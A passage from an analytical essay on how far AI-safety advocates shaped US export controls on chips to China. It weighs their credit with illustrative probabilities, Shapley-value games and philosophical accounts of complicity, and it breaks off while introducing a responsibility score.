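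Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies lobbied the White House to get the provisions removed or softened, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, attacked Nvidia's influence. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on December 3. According to Faisal, congressional leaders had needed only Scott's approval to include the bills.

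Advocates may well have helped draft these bills or explain them to other offices. But a coalition that includes both Warren and Banks is too broad for a few fellows to have created. Members of Congress had been asking for tighter controls since 2020, and after the Nvidia affair they had a new and much simpler reason to support them.

The administration was hostile to the advocates but still acted in the name of AI security. In June 2026 a government order led Anthropic, the AI company with the closest ties to the advocates' network, to shut down two of its models. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, The Next Web reported. Complaints about distillation protect the commercial interests of American AI companies as well as national security,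 so officials could make them without fearing an AI catastrophe.

### Why the change of officials is a poor experiment

In January 2025 the president, his aims and most of his staff changed along with the advocates. Any of these changes could explain what happened to the controls, so the transition is not a good natural experiment.

President Trump wanted trade deals, and a former official who had served under both him and Biden told The Wire China that "export controls aren't in vogue" and that little would happen until Trump had settled most of his trade agenda. The clearest case is the software controls, which the administration imposed to pressure Beijing and withdrew when Beijing gave way. Biden's officials had always maintained that export controls were about security and were not negotiable. If Tarun Chhabra and his colleagues had stayed on under Trump, they would probably have lost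 many of the same arguments.

Huang also gained direct access to the president under Trump. Nvidia had fought the controls under Biden with little success, partly by telling officials in private that the controls' supporters were dumb or uninformed, according to five people who spoke to The Wire China. In March 2025, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, published a report on chip smuggling, and within an hour Nvidia asked him for a meeting. In August 2025 Trump called the H20 "obsolete", a word two analysts recognised from Nvidia's private arguments. Huang joined Trump's trip to China in May 2026 at the last minute.

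The government had also lost many of the people who might have argued back. In April 2025 Trump fired David Feith, the senior director for technology on the National Security Council, after meeting the far-right activist Laura Loomer. The administration then closed Feith's directorate, which had done much of the work on the controls under Biden. By September, BIS had lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on export policy and licences, and a former official compared the situation to trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists.

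Feith was Trump's own appointee, so these cuts affected many people besides the safety advocates. They removed technical expertise of every kind, and a government that had lost only its safety-motivated staff might have behaved quite differently. The cuts also had mixed effects on China. With fewer people to process applications, licensing almost stopped, which kept chips and tools from Chinese companies that might otherwise have received them.

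The advocates lost their posts when the government changed, but they kept their money, research and contacts. Khan continued to defend strict limits in public. Lennart Heim of RAND calculated that a Blackwell B300 with half its performance removed would still outperform an H100, which helped critics explain why selling such a chip would matter. Anthropic lobbied for the controls, and Horizon fellows worked in Congress.

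Some invented figures illustrate how much the confounders matter. Suppose there was initially a 50% chance that the controls needed the advocates in office to stay strict. Under an ordinary president, the controls might loosen 90% of the time if they needed the advocates and 20% of the time if they did not, so seeing them loosen would raise the probability to 82%. Under a president who bargains with export controls and listens to Nvidia, the 20% figure might be 60%, and the same observation would raise the probability only to 60%. If a rule like November's had a 15% chance of appearing when the advocates were necessary and a 50% chance when they were not, its appearance would then lower the probability to 31%.

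Comparing measures under the same president is more useful, since his trade aims and staffing applied to all of them. Measures with more support outside the advocates' network survived better. The equipment controls, which Washington had wanted before CSET opened, became tighter. The limits on AI chips, where the advocates seem to have had more influence, became looser, although Congress and parts of the cabinet resisted. The reporting duty and the control on model weights, which came closest to the advocates' distinctive concerns, disappeared.

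This pattern fits the view that the advocates contributed most to the chip limits and the rules on training, and least to the equipment controls. It also has a commercial explanation. Nvidia had more influence with the president than the equipment makers did, and the reporting duty and weight controls burdened American AI companies, so an administration opposed to regulation would have wanted to lift them anyway.

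### Belief in superintelligence

Officials in the two administrations also differed on how near they thought AGI was. Brookings argued in February 2026 that the case for the strictest controls depends on this. It started from a January 2026 article in which Sullivan and Tal Feldman asked whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time. They favoured tightening controls "to the limits of enforceability" if superintelligence is near and hard to copy, because a lead of even a few years could then be decisive. Brookings accepted that reasoning but thought AI had levelled off, in which case a ban would make American companies lose the high end of the world's largest chip market and help Chinese chipmakers fill it, for little benefit.

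Models kept improving quickly through 2026, contrary to the claim that progress had levelled off. The argument's other claim, that strict controls make sense only if superintelligence is near, matters more for judging the advocates' influence. If it is right, strict controls need officials who take superintelligence seriously. Before ChatGPT, such people came disproportionately from the advocates' circles, so in that case the advocates would have been very hard to replace in 2022.

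Brookings cites some support for this from Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*. Miller thinks the 2022 controls really came about because National Security Council staff had decided that better chips would lead to better AI. He connects that view to scaling laws, the regular improvement researchers had observed in models as they trained them with more data and compute. Advocates had been among the first in Washington to draw policy conclusions from that research.

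But an official can believe that more chips make better AI without expecting superintelligence. Alan Estevez wanted to stop China from building better weapons, and McCaul and Cotton wanted to stop hypersonic missiles. Sponsors of a Blackwell ban need only think the chips would help the Chinese military or Chinese companies. Any of these reasons can justify a strict limit, although believing that superintelligence is imminent probably makes people willing to sacrifice more for it.

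The events of autumn 2026 offer only weak support for the Brookings view. The administration replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in September and tightened the chip controls two months later. A change in official vocabulary is poor evidence of what officials believe. Although BIS referred to "super intelligence (SI) chips" in the first sentence of its announcement, it justified the rule by the need to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing restrictions.

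### Creating a policy and keeping it

That justification depends on the limits of 2022 and 2023. Without them, Chinese companies could have bought the chips directly, and nobody would have needed a rule against renting them in Singapore. The November rule also uses the older rules' chip categories and measure of processing performance, and it keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. Officials hostile to effective altruism were extending a system that former CSET staff had helped to build. If those staff were necessary for the 2022 chip limits, they share some of the credit or blame for the 2026 rule, even though they had no part in writing it.

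By 2026 the controls no longer depended on the officials who wrote them. Rubio, Bessent and the committee chairmen had their own reasons to defend them, and by December the strongest pressure for new restrictions came from Congress. A ban passed by Congress would also be harder to undo than the Biden-era rules. Trump could lift the H20 ban in exchange for a share of Nvidia's revenue because his own administration had imposed it, but he would not be able to make such a deal over a statutory ban, at least for its first 18 months.

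The record since 2025 is also evidence about what would have happened if nobody had imposed the chip limits in 2022. The Biden administration had two more years in office, so it might have imposed them soon after ChatGPT's release. After January 2025, they would have needed approval from Trump, who treated such controls as something to trade. He did ban the H20, but only for about four months, and the system for doing so was already in place when he took office. His administration probably would not have built a countrywide limit from nothing.

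This makes the advocates' probable effect on timing somewhat larger. In the earlier invented example, a rule had a 50% chance of arriving at the end of each year without the advocates, so on average they brought it forward by two years. Suppose instead that the chance was 50% in each of the first two years and then fell to 20% a year under a less willing government. There is still a 75% chance that the rule arrives within two years. In the remaining quarter of cases it takes seven years on average, and the overall average rises to

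1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 7 × 1/4 = 2.75 years.

The figures are only illustrative, and a scandal like Nvidia's could have raised the odds again in 2026. But an estimate of how soon a policy would have come without the advocates has to allow for elections. Advocates who act while a government is willing may bring a policy forward by more than that government's willingness would suggest.

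## Dividing credit with Shapley values

The October 2022 chip limits may have depended on the advocates, the officials and the China hawks all taking part. If so, each group's but-for effect is the whole policy, and adding up the three effects counts that policy three times.

The sum comes out wrong because the effect of each group, advocates or hawks, is measured against a world that lacks only that group. If the result needed both groups, removing either would have prevented it, so each is credited with the whole result and the sum is too large. If either group could have replaced the other, as with Newton and Leibniz, removing just one would have changed nothing, so the sum is zero.

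Some writers see no problem in this. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) describes two people who together save two lives, when neither could have saved anyone alone. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, it concludes that each should count two lives saved. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* applies similar reasoning to voting. A vote with a one in ten million chance of deciding an election worth $10 billion has an expected value of $1,000. A voter who claimed only a tiny share of the $10 billion would value that vote at less than a cent and might not cast it.

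This is good advice for one person deciding what to do, but it causes double counting when people add up their claims. If one group recruits a donor, another recommends the charity, and the gift needed both, each group can claim the whole gift. Similarly, Open Philanthropy, CSET and a former CSET researcher in the White House might each say truthfully that the chip limits would not have happened without them, and a reader who added up their reports would count the policy three times. Treating the whole network as one actor removes the double counting within it, but the network's claim still overlaps with those of the hawks and the officials.

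Sempere argues that but-for reasoning can also lead people with a common goal to choose badly. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. If both give to a project that needs $2,000, together they produce 15 units of good. If they fund separate smaller projects, they produce 10 units each, or 20 in all. But each has a but-for effect of 15 in the joint project and only 10 in a separate one, so they may both choose the joint project. If each got credit for half of the 15, or 7.5, they would prefer the separate projects.

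### How the formula works

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method for dividing joint results. *A value for n-person games* (2009), a reprint of his paper, explains that he wanted to put a value on the prospect of playing a game. A game can be any joint undertaking. Its players are the people or groups who might take part, and a coalition is any set of players. The analyst must state what each coalition would achieve by itself.

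To find one player's share, imagine the players joining one at a time, and note how much the result improves when this player joins. The share is the average improvement over every order in which the players could join. For a game with n players, the formula is

share of player i = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The sum covers every coalition S that does not include player i. S has s members, and v(S) is what they would achieve on their own. An exclamation mark after a whole number means the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to that number, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. By convention, 0! is 1. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which the members of S, and nobody else, join before player i.

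Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what all the players achieve together.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the result has separate parts, a player's share of the whole is the sum of their shares of the parts.

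Efficiency rules out double counting. Sempere also likes that the shares of credit don't depend on who acted first. If order mattered, Alice could wait until Bob had paid his $1,000 and then claim credit for all 15 units.

The three games below apply the formula to a rule like the October 2022 controls. O stands for the senior officials who could approve it. A stands for the safety-motivated advocates, including the former CSET staff who worked on the rule in the White House. H stands for the China hawks in Congress and the security agencies, who had pressed for restrictions and built the earlier ones. The numbers are all illustrative, because nobody has measured what any of these groups would have achieved alone.

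### Game one: either push is enough

In the first game, the rule passes if the officials act and either the advocates or the hawks push for it. The three players can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | Player who completes the rule |
|---|---|
| O, A, H | A |
| O, H, A | H |
| A, O, H | O |
| H, O, A | O |
| A, H, O | O |
| H, A, O | O |

The officials complete the rule in four of the six orders, so their share is 2/3. The advocates and the hawks each complete it in one order, so they get 1/6 each. The formula also gives the advocates 1/6. They add something only when they join a coalition of the officials alone, and that coalition has one member, so its weight is 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6.

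Removing either the advocates or the hawks alone changes nothing, because the other group is still pushing. The but-for effects in this game do add up to 1, but the officials get all the credit.

Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, analyse a legal case with the same structure. Three firms pour chemicals into a pond where someone is raising salmon. The fish die if the total exceeds 75 units. One firm pours in 50 units and the others 30 each, so the fish die only if the largest polluter and at least one other firm pollute. Under the but-for test, the largest polluter pays for everything, which Ferey and Dehez think is hardly fair. The Shapley shares are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

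The but-for test and the Shapley value differ because the but-for test measures only what a player adds after everyone else has joined. A small polluter adds nothing at that point, but it would complete the harm if only the largest polluter had joined before it. The Shapley value counts both situations.

Each group's share shrinks as more groups could have persuaded the officials on their own. If there are n such groups, the officials join first in 1/(n + 1) of the orders, and in those orders whichever group joins next completes the rule. Each group therefore gets 1/(n(n + 1)) of the credit, and the officials get the remaining n/(n + 1). With ten groups, each would get 1/110.

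In Sempere's example of a job with seven qualified applicants, the same formula gives the organisation 87.5 of the 100 units of good and each applicant about 1.8. (Sempere's own figures, 85.7 and 2.4, are the right ones for six applicants.)

Game one fits the equipment controls fairly well, because the hawks were already pressing for them. The officials' large share also makes sense, since the hawks in Congress could not make the Commerce Department act. But the game has only two results, rule or no rule, so the advocates get no credit for speeding up the equipment rules.

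### Game two: the rule needs everyone

Now suppose the rule passes only if the officials, the advocates and the hawks all take part. The last group to join makes it pass, and each group is last in two of the six possible orders. Each group's Shapley value is therefore 1/3, although its but-for effect is 1, because the rule would fail without it.

The limits on AI chips are the best candidate for this game. The hawks had supplied the legal tools but not the idea of a countrywide limit. That idea seems to have emerged while former CSET staff were working on the plan, which the officials had to approve.

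It is less certain that the advocates were necessary than that the other two players were. If another group could have replaced the advocates, their share of the credit would be less than 1/3.

### Game three: partial results

The October 2022 controls combined equipment rules, chip limits and other measures, so some parts could have existed without the rest. In the third game, the officials and the hawks alone would have produced 0.6 of the policy, and the officials and the advocates alone 0.3, perhaps a narrow rule on equipment. All three together would have produced the whole policy, or 1, and the hawks and advocates would have produced none of it without the officials.

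The advocates add 0.3 if they join just after the officials and before the hawks. They add 0.4 in each of the two orders in which they join last with the officials and hawks already in place: O, H, A and H, O, A. In the other three orders they join before the officials and add nothing. Their share is

(0.3 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 6 = 0.18.

The same method gives the hawks 0.33 and the officials 0.48. Without the advocates, the policy falls from 1 to 0.6, so their but-for effect is 0.4, more than twice their share. The but-for effects of all three players add up to 2.1.

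This game best matches the conclusion that the advocates shaped and sped up controls that the government already partly wanted. The 0.6 can be calculated from the two main parts of the rule. Suppose the equipment rules and the chip limits each make up half of the policy, and the officials and hawks alone would have produced 0.9 of the equipment half but only 0.3 of the chip half. The average is 0.6. Suppose also that the officials and advocates alone would have produced 0.3 of each half. The advocates' share is then 0.08 of the equipment rules and 0.28 of the chip limits. By the additivity axiom, their share of the whole policy is the average of the two, again 0.18.

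A reader who thinks Biden would have imposed chip limits soon after ChatGPT's release would choose a number above 0.6, while one who thinks the limits would have been delayed until Trump's term, when he might have bargained them away, would choose a lower one. The following table varies only this number. All its figures are illustrative, and some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Policy without the advocates | Advocates' but-for effect | Advocates' share | Hawks' share | Officials' share |
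|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The advocates' share changes only a third as fast as their but-for effect, so two people whose estimates of that effect differ by 0.6 will differ by only 0.2 on the share. Even if the officials and hawks alone would have produced the entire policy, the advocates get a share of 0.05, because they could have produced some of it if the hawks had been absent. If the officials and hawks alone would have produced nothing, the advocates' share rises to 0.38. With these players and assumptions, then, the advocates deserve some of the credit but not most of it.

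The 0.3 is even harder to estimate than the 0.6, because we have to imagine an American government under no pressure from China hawks. But it matters less. Raising it from 0 to 0.6, with the other numbers unchanged, moves the advocates' share from 0.13 to 0.23.

Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, suggests handling such uncertainty by averaging the shares over the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. If 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 are equally likely in this game, the advocates' average share is 0.18, the same as if 0.6 were certain, so the range of shares, from 0.05 to 0.32, is more informative than the average.

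A version of the Banzhaf index, which was designed to measure voting power, gives similar results. Braham and van Hees, who start from the NESS test, prefer it in *Degrees of Causation*. It gives equal weight to each coalition that a player could join, while the Shapley value gives equal weight to each order of joining, and it then scales the results to add up to 1. The advocates get 1/5 instead of 1/6 in game one, the same 1/3 in game two, and 0.18 in game three. In these games, changing the index affects the advocates' share much less than changing which players are included.

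### Who counts as a player

In game two, the advocates count as one player. If we instead count Open Philanthropy, CSET and the former CSET staff in the White House as three players, and assume that the rule needed all of them, there are five necessary players with 1/5 each. The advocates' joint share then rises from 1/3 to 3/5, even though nobody has done anything different.

*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this problem in markets where companies pay people for AI training data. A seller can open several accounts and divide one dataset among them. If one of n necessary players splits into k necessary players, their joint share becomes k/(n + k − 1), which approaches 1 as k grows. Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment method can always pay each account its exact Shapley value and also prevent sellers from gaining by splitting.

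*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) shows that a voter who splits in two can at most double their Shapley share and may lose much of it. In game one, if the advocates are four groups rather than one, and each could have persuaded the officials alone, their joint share falls from 1/6 to about 0.13. A critic can therefore give the advocates more credit or blame by arguing that every one of their organisations was necessary, while a defender can give them less by arguing that the organisations were substitutes for one another.

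Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to group accounts that appear to belong together before calculating the shares. An obvious way to group the advocates' organisations is by funder, but a shared funder is much weaker evidence of a single actor than a shared owner is. RAND is much older than its grants from Open Philanthropy, and members of the network have disagreed about policy.

Another difficulty is that the former CSET staff were also officials. They worked for the president, but the White House may have hired them for what they had learned at CSET. In the five-player game, classing them as officials reduces the advocates' joint share from 3/5 to 2/5.

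It is also unclear who or what should count as a player. In a puzzle from *Shapley Values II*, by Ozzie Gooen, a woman rescues drowning puppies after a stranger's loud phone call draws her attention to them. In another version, the noise comes from a rock. If the rescue needed the noise, the formula would divide the credit equally between the woman and the stranger or rock. Similarly, if China's military build-up counts as a fourth necessary player in game two, the advocates' share falls from 1/3 to 1/4. There may be good reasons to leave it out when dividing credit among Americans, but they have to come from outside the formula.

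Shapley values can also give credit to replacements who never acted. Sempere uses the example of the Iodine Global Network, which promotes iodised salt. He says that if another organisation would otherwise have taken its place, the network should get half the credit for the benefits. The other half would then go to an organisation that did none of the work. Ferey and Dehez avoid this by counting only people who contributed. Under that rule, the hawks would still be players because they pushed for restrictions, but a Pentagon analyst who might have proposed the chip limits and never did would not.

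The shares also don't reflect effort. In one of Sempere's examples, an altruist carries out a project that needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. Peter only tells her about it, while Pamela tells her about it, pays half the cost and does half the work. Peter and Pamela get the same share if the project needed each of them. Similarly, Jason Matheny's single sentence to Congress about equipment controls could get as much credit as Saif Khan's long study of them, if the policy had needed both. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez 2016) shows that a weighted version of the formula can match a legal procedure that divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility, but someone still has to choose the weights.

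### Coalitions that never existed

Even with an agreed list of players, the formula requires a value for every possible coalition. Three players can form seven coalitions, and ten can form 1,023. We can observe the result of only one, the coalition that includes everyone.

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, think Shapley values are unusable for many kinds of social change because nobody knows how many people the change requires. The method works for two farmers moving a rock that is too heavy for either of them alone, since they know that it takes exactly two people and can credit each with half. In a campaign against a harmful custom, the custom may collapse once enough people abandon it, but nobody knows in advance how many are enough, and past cases may be too few or too different to help.

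Export controls have the same problem because nobody knows how many papers, letters or persistent officials it took to produce the chip limits, and there is no set of similar countries, some with advocates and some without, to compare. Sempere concedes that one weakness of the method is that we can't observe what would have happened otherwise.

This objection also applies to the but-for test, but that test requires only one unobserved world for each actor. Estimating the advocates' but-for effect means imagining the policy without them, and the measures of 2015 to 2020 provide at least some evidence about that. Shapley values give a consistent total, but they require more guesswork, because the advocates' share also depends on what they could have done without the hawks, and there is almost no evidence about that.

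### Choosing what to fund

Many critics accept Shapley values as a way to divide credit afterwards but think they mislead donors who are deciding what to fund. Suppose a donor has $5,000. One project would save three lives with that amount and has no use for more, but there is a 99.9% chance that someone else will fund it anyway. Another project would save one life and has no other funder.

A simple Shapley calculation treats the two possible funders of the larger project as interchangeable and credits each with one and a half lives. The donor would get credit for only one life by funding the smaller project, so the donor funds the larger one, and three people live. If the donor had funded the smaller project instead, almost four people would have lived on average. The but-for test correctly favors the smaller project, because the donor's money would save one life there and only 0.003 lives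 on average in the larger project.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a similar objection to the story of Alice and Bob. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 to the joint project, Alice can either complete it and create 15 units of good or create 10 elsewhere. She should complete it, but her Shapley share would be only 7.5. Ord suggested treating Bob's payment as fixed and applying the formula only to people whose decisions are still open. If Alice is the only one left, her Shapley share equals her but-for effect.

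Sempere replies that treating other people's commitments as fixed lets them manipulate you. Bob could commit early to a charity he loves for family reasons, knowing that Alice would then add her money instead of funding better causes. Sempere sees this as a dispute more about decision theory, the study of rational choice, than about Shapley values. His reply is persuasive for large funders that deal with each other year after year, but much less so when a stranger has already paid and will never know what Alice did.

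Another reply is that the simple calculation leaves out the donor's other options. Suppose that each coalition does the best it can and that the other funder is certain to pay. Either funder alone would then save three lives. If the donor takes the smaller project, the two together save four lives, and the donor's share is two. If both pay for the larger project, they save only three, and the donor's share is one and a half. The fuller calculation therefore gives the donor more credit for choosing the smaller project.

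Sempere answers one of Parfit's examples the same way. Rescuing a hundred trapped miners takes four people. Five are available, and one of them could instead save ten other people alone. With Sempere's inputs, that person's share is 28 lives if they save the ten and 26 if they help rescue the miners.

These replies successfully defend the formula, but they make it unnecessary for the decision. The donor's share is larger under one plan only because that plan saves four lives in total and the other saves three, and anyone who can do the fuller calculation already knows those totals.

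A funder in 2020 who expected the equipment controls to resemble game one should not have paid for more work on them just to earn a 1/6 share, because the hawks would have got the rule anyway. If the funder expected the chip limits to resemble game two, a grant could have decided whether they happened, and the 1/3 share would have understated how much depended on the grant. Open Philanthropy was also so large that its grants might have changed other donors' plans, so it could not treat those plans as fixed.

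## Blame for escalation

Critics who blame the advocates for worsening the rivalry with China make three claims: the policies escalated the rivalry, the advocates helped bring those policies about, and they were at fault for doing so. One of these claims can be true when another is false. If nobody could have foreseen a policy's effects, advocates who supported it may have helped cause harm without being at fault. An advocate can also be at fault for a reckless proposal that did no damage.

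### Did the controls make the rivalry worse?

Escalation could mean that China put more effort into its own chips and AI, that it retaliated, or that war became more likely.

Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review that the controls feed a self-fulfilling prophecy. In his account, American officials restricted China's chips because they believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage. Chinese officials now know this, so each government has reason to fear the other's progress and speed up its own, creating the race that was supposed to justify the controls. Alan Estevez, the former head of BIS, told The Wire China that nothing the United States did would have changed China's course. He pointed to Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, and to what he saw as China's habit of learning a foreign technology and then undercutting the companies that sell it.

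The dates support Estevez's account of China's aims. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* notes that China's 13th Five-Year Plan (2016–2020) made technological self-reliance a national priority. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, linked 6.4 million Chinese patents to scientific papers that used the same technical phrases. Papers from China accounted for 1% of those links in 2000 and 26% in 2025, while the American share fell from 32% to 17%. China overtook the United States in 2021, the year before the October 2022 controls.

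However, a country can produce the science behind its patents and still be unable to make the best chips. The trend began long before October 2022, but earlier American restrictions, such as those on supercomputers in 2015 and Huawei in 2019, may have contributed to it. Even if China was always going to seek self-sufficiency, the controls could have made it try harder.

There is some evidence that US policy made Chinese AI developers more active. *U.S. Technological Containment* tracked forks, which are copies of a software project that developers make to modify it. Around major US policy events, weekly forks of Chinese projects involving large language models rose by 0.143 per project, compared with 0.012 for American ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also gave more attention to methods that need less computing power. The comparison with American projects helps to rule out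 a worldwide surge of interest in AI, but Chinese developers may have had other reasons to become more active, including their own government's support for open-source software. Copying an open model is also not a hostile act, and many American developers adopted Chinese models too.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a Brookings analysis arguing that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress, because engineers have had to learn to do more with fewer chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a mathematical model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up a rival's own innovation and very lenient ones are easy for the rival to evade. The model shows that controls can backfire, but it can't show whether these did. Estevez accepts that the controls will lose their effect as China catches up, but he says that China still cannot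 make comparable chips, partly because it lacks the machines. The controls may therefore have increased China's effort while slowing its progress.

Triolo and Estevez also disagree about what China was retaliating against. Triolo counts China's bans on exports of critical minerals and rare earths as a response to US controls. Estevez thinks the rare-earth restrictions were a response to President Trump's tariffs, because China would have reacted to the chip controls immediately if it had wanted to. They may partly be describing different measures, since Triolo includes other minerals and Estevez was talking only about rare earths. Estevez's timing argument is also weak, because a government may need years to prepare its own export controls. He conceded that Chinese officials "learned the playbook of chokepoints" by watching the United States.

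In autumn 2025, China expanded its rare-earth export controls right after the Trump administration announced that it would extend Entity List restrictions to listed companies' majority-owned subsidiaries. The timing suggests that China sometimes responds to export controls with its own. But Estevez had considered the same subsidiary rule under Biden and decided against it, so the rule is a poor example of a policy that Biden-era advocates brought about.

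The evidence about war is much thinner. Triolo warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes their chips, and that either government might attack the other's data centres. He offers no evidence that Beijing has considered this, and he thinks Chinese officials have probably not worked through what the American belief in a decisive advantage implies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives some support to a more modest worry about secrecy. Chinese announcements of new supercomputers had often led to US sanctions, so owners may have become more secretive. Governments that know less about each other's machines can more easily assume the worst. However, the number of new Chinese systems in the researchers' database fell in 2021 and 2022 and rose again in 2024, so any increase in secrecy did not stop the researchers from finding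 new systems.

Triolo also claims that US policy has blocked international cooperation on AI safety. US controls probably hindered cooperation, because American blacklists have made it harder for some Chinese organisations to attend conferences, but they did not end it. Britain launched the Bletchley Park process, a series of international meetings on AI safety, in 2023, after the first chip controls, and Triolo himself says it made much progress over the next 18 months. China presented its own AI safety institute at the Paris summit in February 2025.

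The controls probably escalated the rivalry somewhat, because they gave China more reason to replace American technology and an example of how to use choke points. Nobody has measured how much of its effort China would have made without the controls.

### Advocates who argued against a race

Any blame for the advocates' overall effect has to take into account their attempts to calm the rivalry. Open Philanthropy paid for CSET's launch partly because it feared the pursuit of technological superiority would make arms races worse. In an online discussion among effective altruists in late 2024, one participant remembered the early CSET as "very anti-escalatory". According to this person, its researchers showed that Chinese AI was less advanced than many people in Washington believed, and effective altruists helped because they thought false fears were making an arms race more likely. Another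 participant praised Helen Toner of CSET for writing against hawkish views of China.

Others in the discussion disagreed. One called the export controls a central example of hawkishness because their aim was to beat China in AI. The person who had defended CSET agreed that its work on the controls was more ambiguous, but said some supporters liked the controls because they held China back without speeding up American AI.

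These recollections come from people with a stake in the answer, but the published record partly supports them. Many of CSET's findings made China look weaker, including several that the USCC cited. In March 2021 Saif Khan told the Senate that the United States should tighten controls on advanced chips and also look for ways to work with China to build confidence and avoid a race to the bottom.

The same research could encourage or discourage escalation. CSET's finding that China relied on foreign chipmaking machines gave officials a reason to worry less about Chinese AI, but it also showed them which exports to cut off. The two effects are hard to compare because export controls are published in the Federal Register, while nobody records a panic that a good briefing prevented. A list of visible results will therefore make the advocates look more hawkish than they were.

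The policy world may also have made the advocates more hawkish. One participant suspected that people's views shifted this way after they worked in Washington, where it is damaging to say both that AI will be very powerful and that there is no hurry to beat China to it.

We therefore can't be sure whether the advocates made the rivalry worse overall. Their contribution to the controls is much better documented than any calming effect, but that is partly because calming effects are harder to document.

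### Harm that nobody caused alone

Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if that act alone makes no difference. On this view, if the controls did harm, the advocates could still have acted wrongly in helping to secure them, even if the China hawks would have succeeded without them.

Parfit's main example is of two men who shoot someone at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson 2004) explains that Parfit looked for the smallest set of acts without which the harm would not have happened. In this example, the set contains both shots. If either the advocates or the hawks could have persuaded the government on their own, the set contains both groups' lobbying, and neither group can excuse itself by pointing to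 the other.

Petersson argues that each act's causal role in the harm could make it wrong, since that role puts it in the set. Merely belonging to the same group as someone who did harm is not enough to make an act wrong.

Parfit later changed his mind. In his unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "we never need to appeal" to the effects of what groups do together. He now thought that neither gunman individually acted wrongly given all the facts, although the two together did. But blame depends on what people intend and what they have reason to believe. If each man meant to kill and did not know about the other, both deserve full blame for attempted murder. If they agreed to shoot together, each also made the other's shot more likely.

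On this later view, "it would have happened anyway" excuses an advocate only if the advocate had good reason to be certain of it. Parfit argued that a person should hold back if doing so does no harm and there is even a slight chance that enough others will too. The excuse is therefore weaker for the AI chip limits than for the equipment controls, which the government was already seeking before CSET opened. Advocates and hawks who encouraged each other could not use the excuse for either policy.

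The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz reaches a stricter conclusion. He discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which killed tens of thousands of civilians. According to Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, about 8,000 men flew in 1,000 planes, and just as many people would have died if 999 had flown, so each crewman could truthfully say that he made no difference. Kutz still holds people accountable for harm they intentionally take part in, "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*).

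Kutz holds that people take part in this sense when they intend to do their share of a common project. Two friends planning a picnic have a common project even if one buys only the wine and the other only the cheese. The White House team that wrote the chip controls clearly had one too, so under Kutz's principle, its members are accountable for any harm the controls did, even if another team would have written the same rule.

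It is harder to say whether the principle covers a researcher at CSET whose papers recommended something narrower. Kutz imagines Miriam, a pacifist who works in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department pays for and will probably use in weapons. When she says she only works in the lab, Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. By the same reasoning, someone who writes plans for restricting China's chips cannot easily disclaim responsibility for how officials use them.

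Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too heavily on psychology, since some people can deceive themselves about their jobs indefinitely. She would look instead at the institutional aims and rules that define a person's role. Her approach would distinguish a National Security Council official, who works to carry out the president's policy, from a university researcher, who can publish advice that the president ignores. The legal philosopher John Gardner rejects Kutz's separation of complicity from making a difference, arguing that accomplices make a difference through the people who commit the act. His account fits the advocates well, since they needed Jake Sullivan and President Biden to act, but it brings back the question of whether those officials would have acted without the advocates.

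Levine thinks the crewmen who bombed Dresden owed regret and self-scrutiny, and perhaps support for peace with Germany after the war, in a way that someone who had stayed home in Iowa did not. He does not think each crewman should be accused of homicide. By the same standard, former CSET staff would have to examine what the controls did and help repair any damage, but they would not each be guilty of starting a race.

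### A score for responsibility

Two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to express such differences in numbers. If someone's act was a cause of the result, their degree of responsibility is

1 / (1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the result depended on that person's act. Someone whose act was not a cause scores zero.

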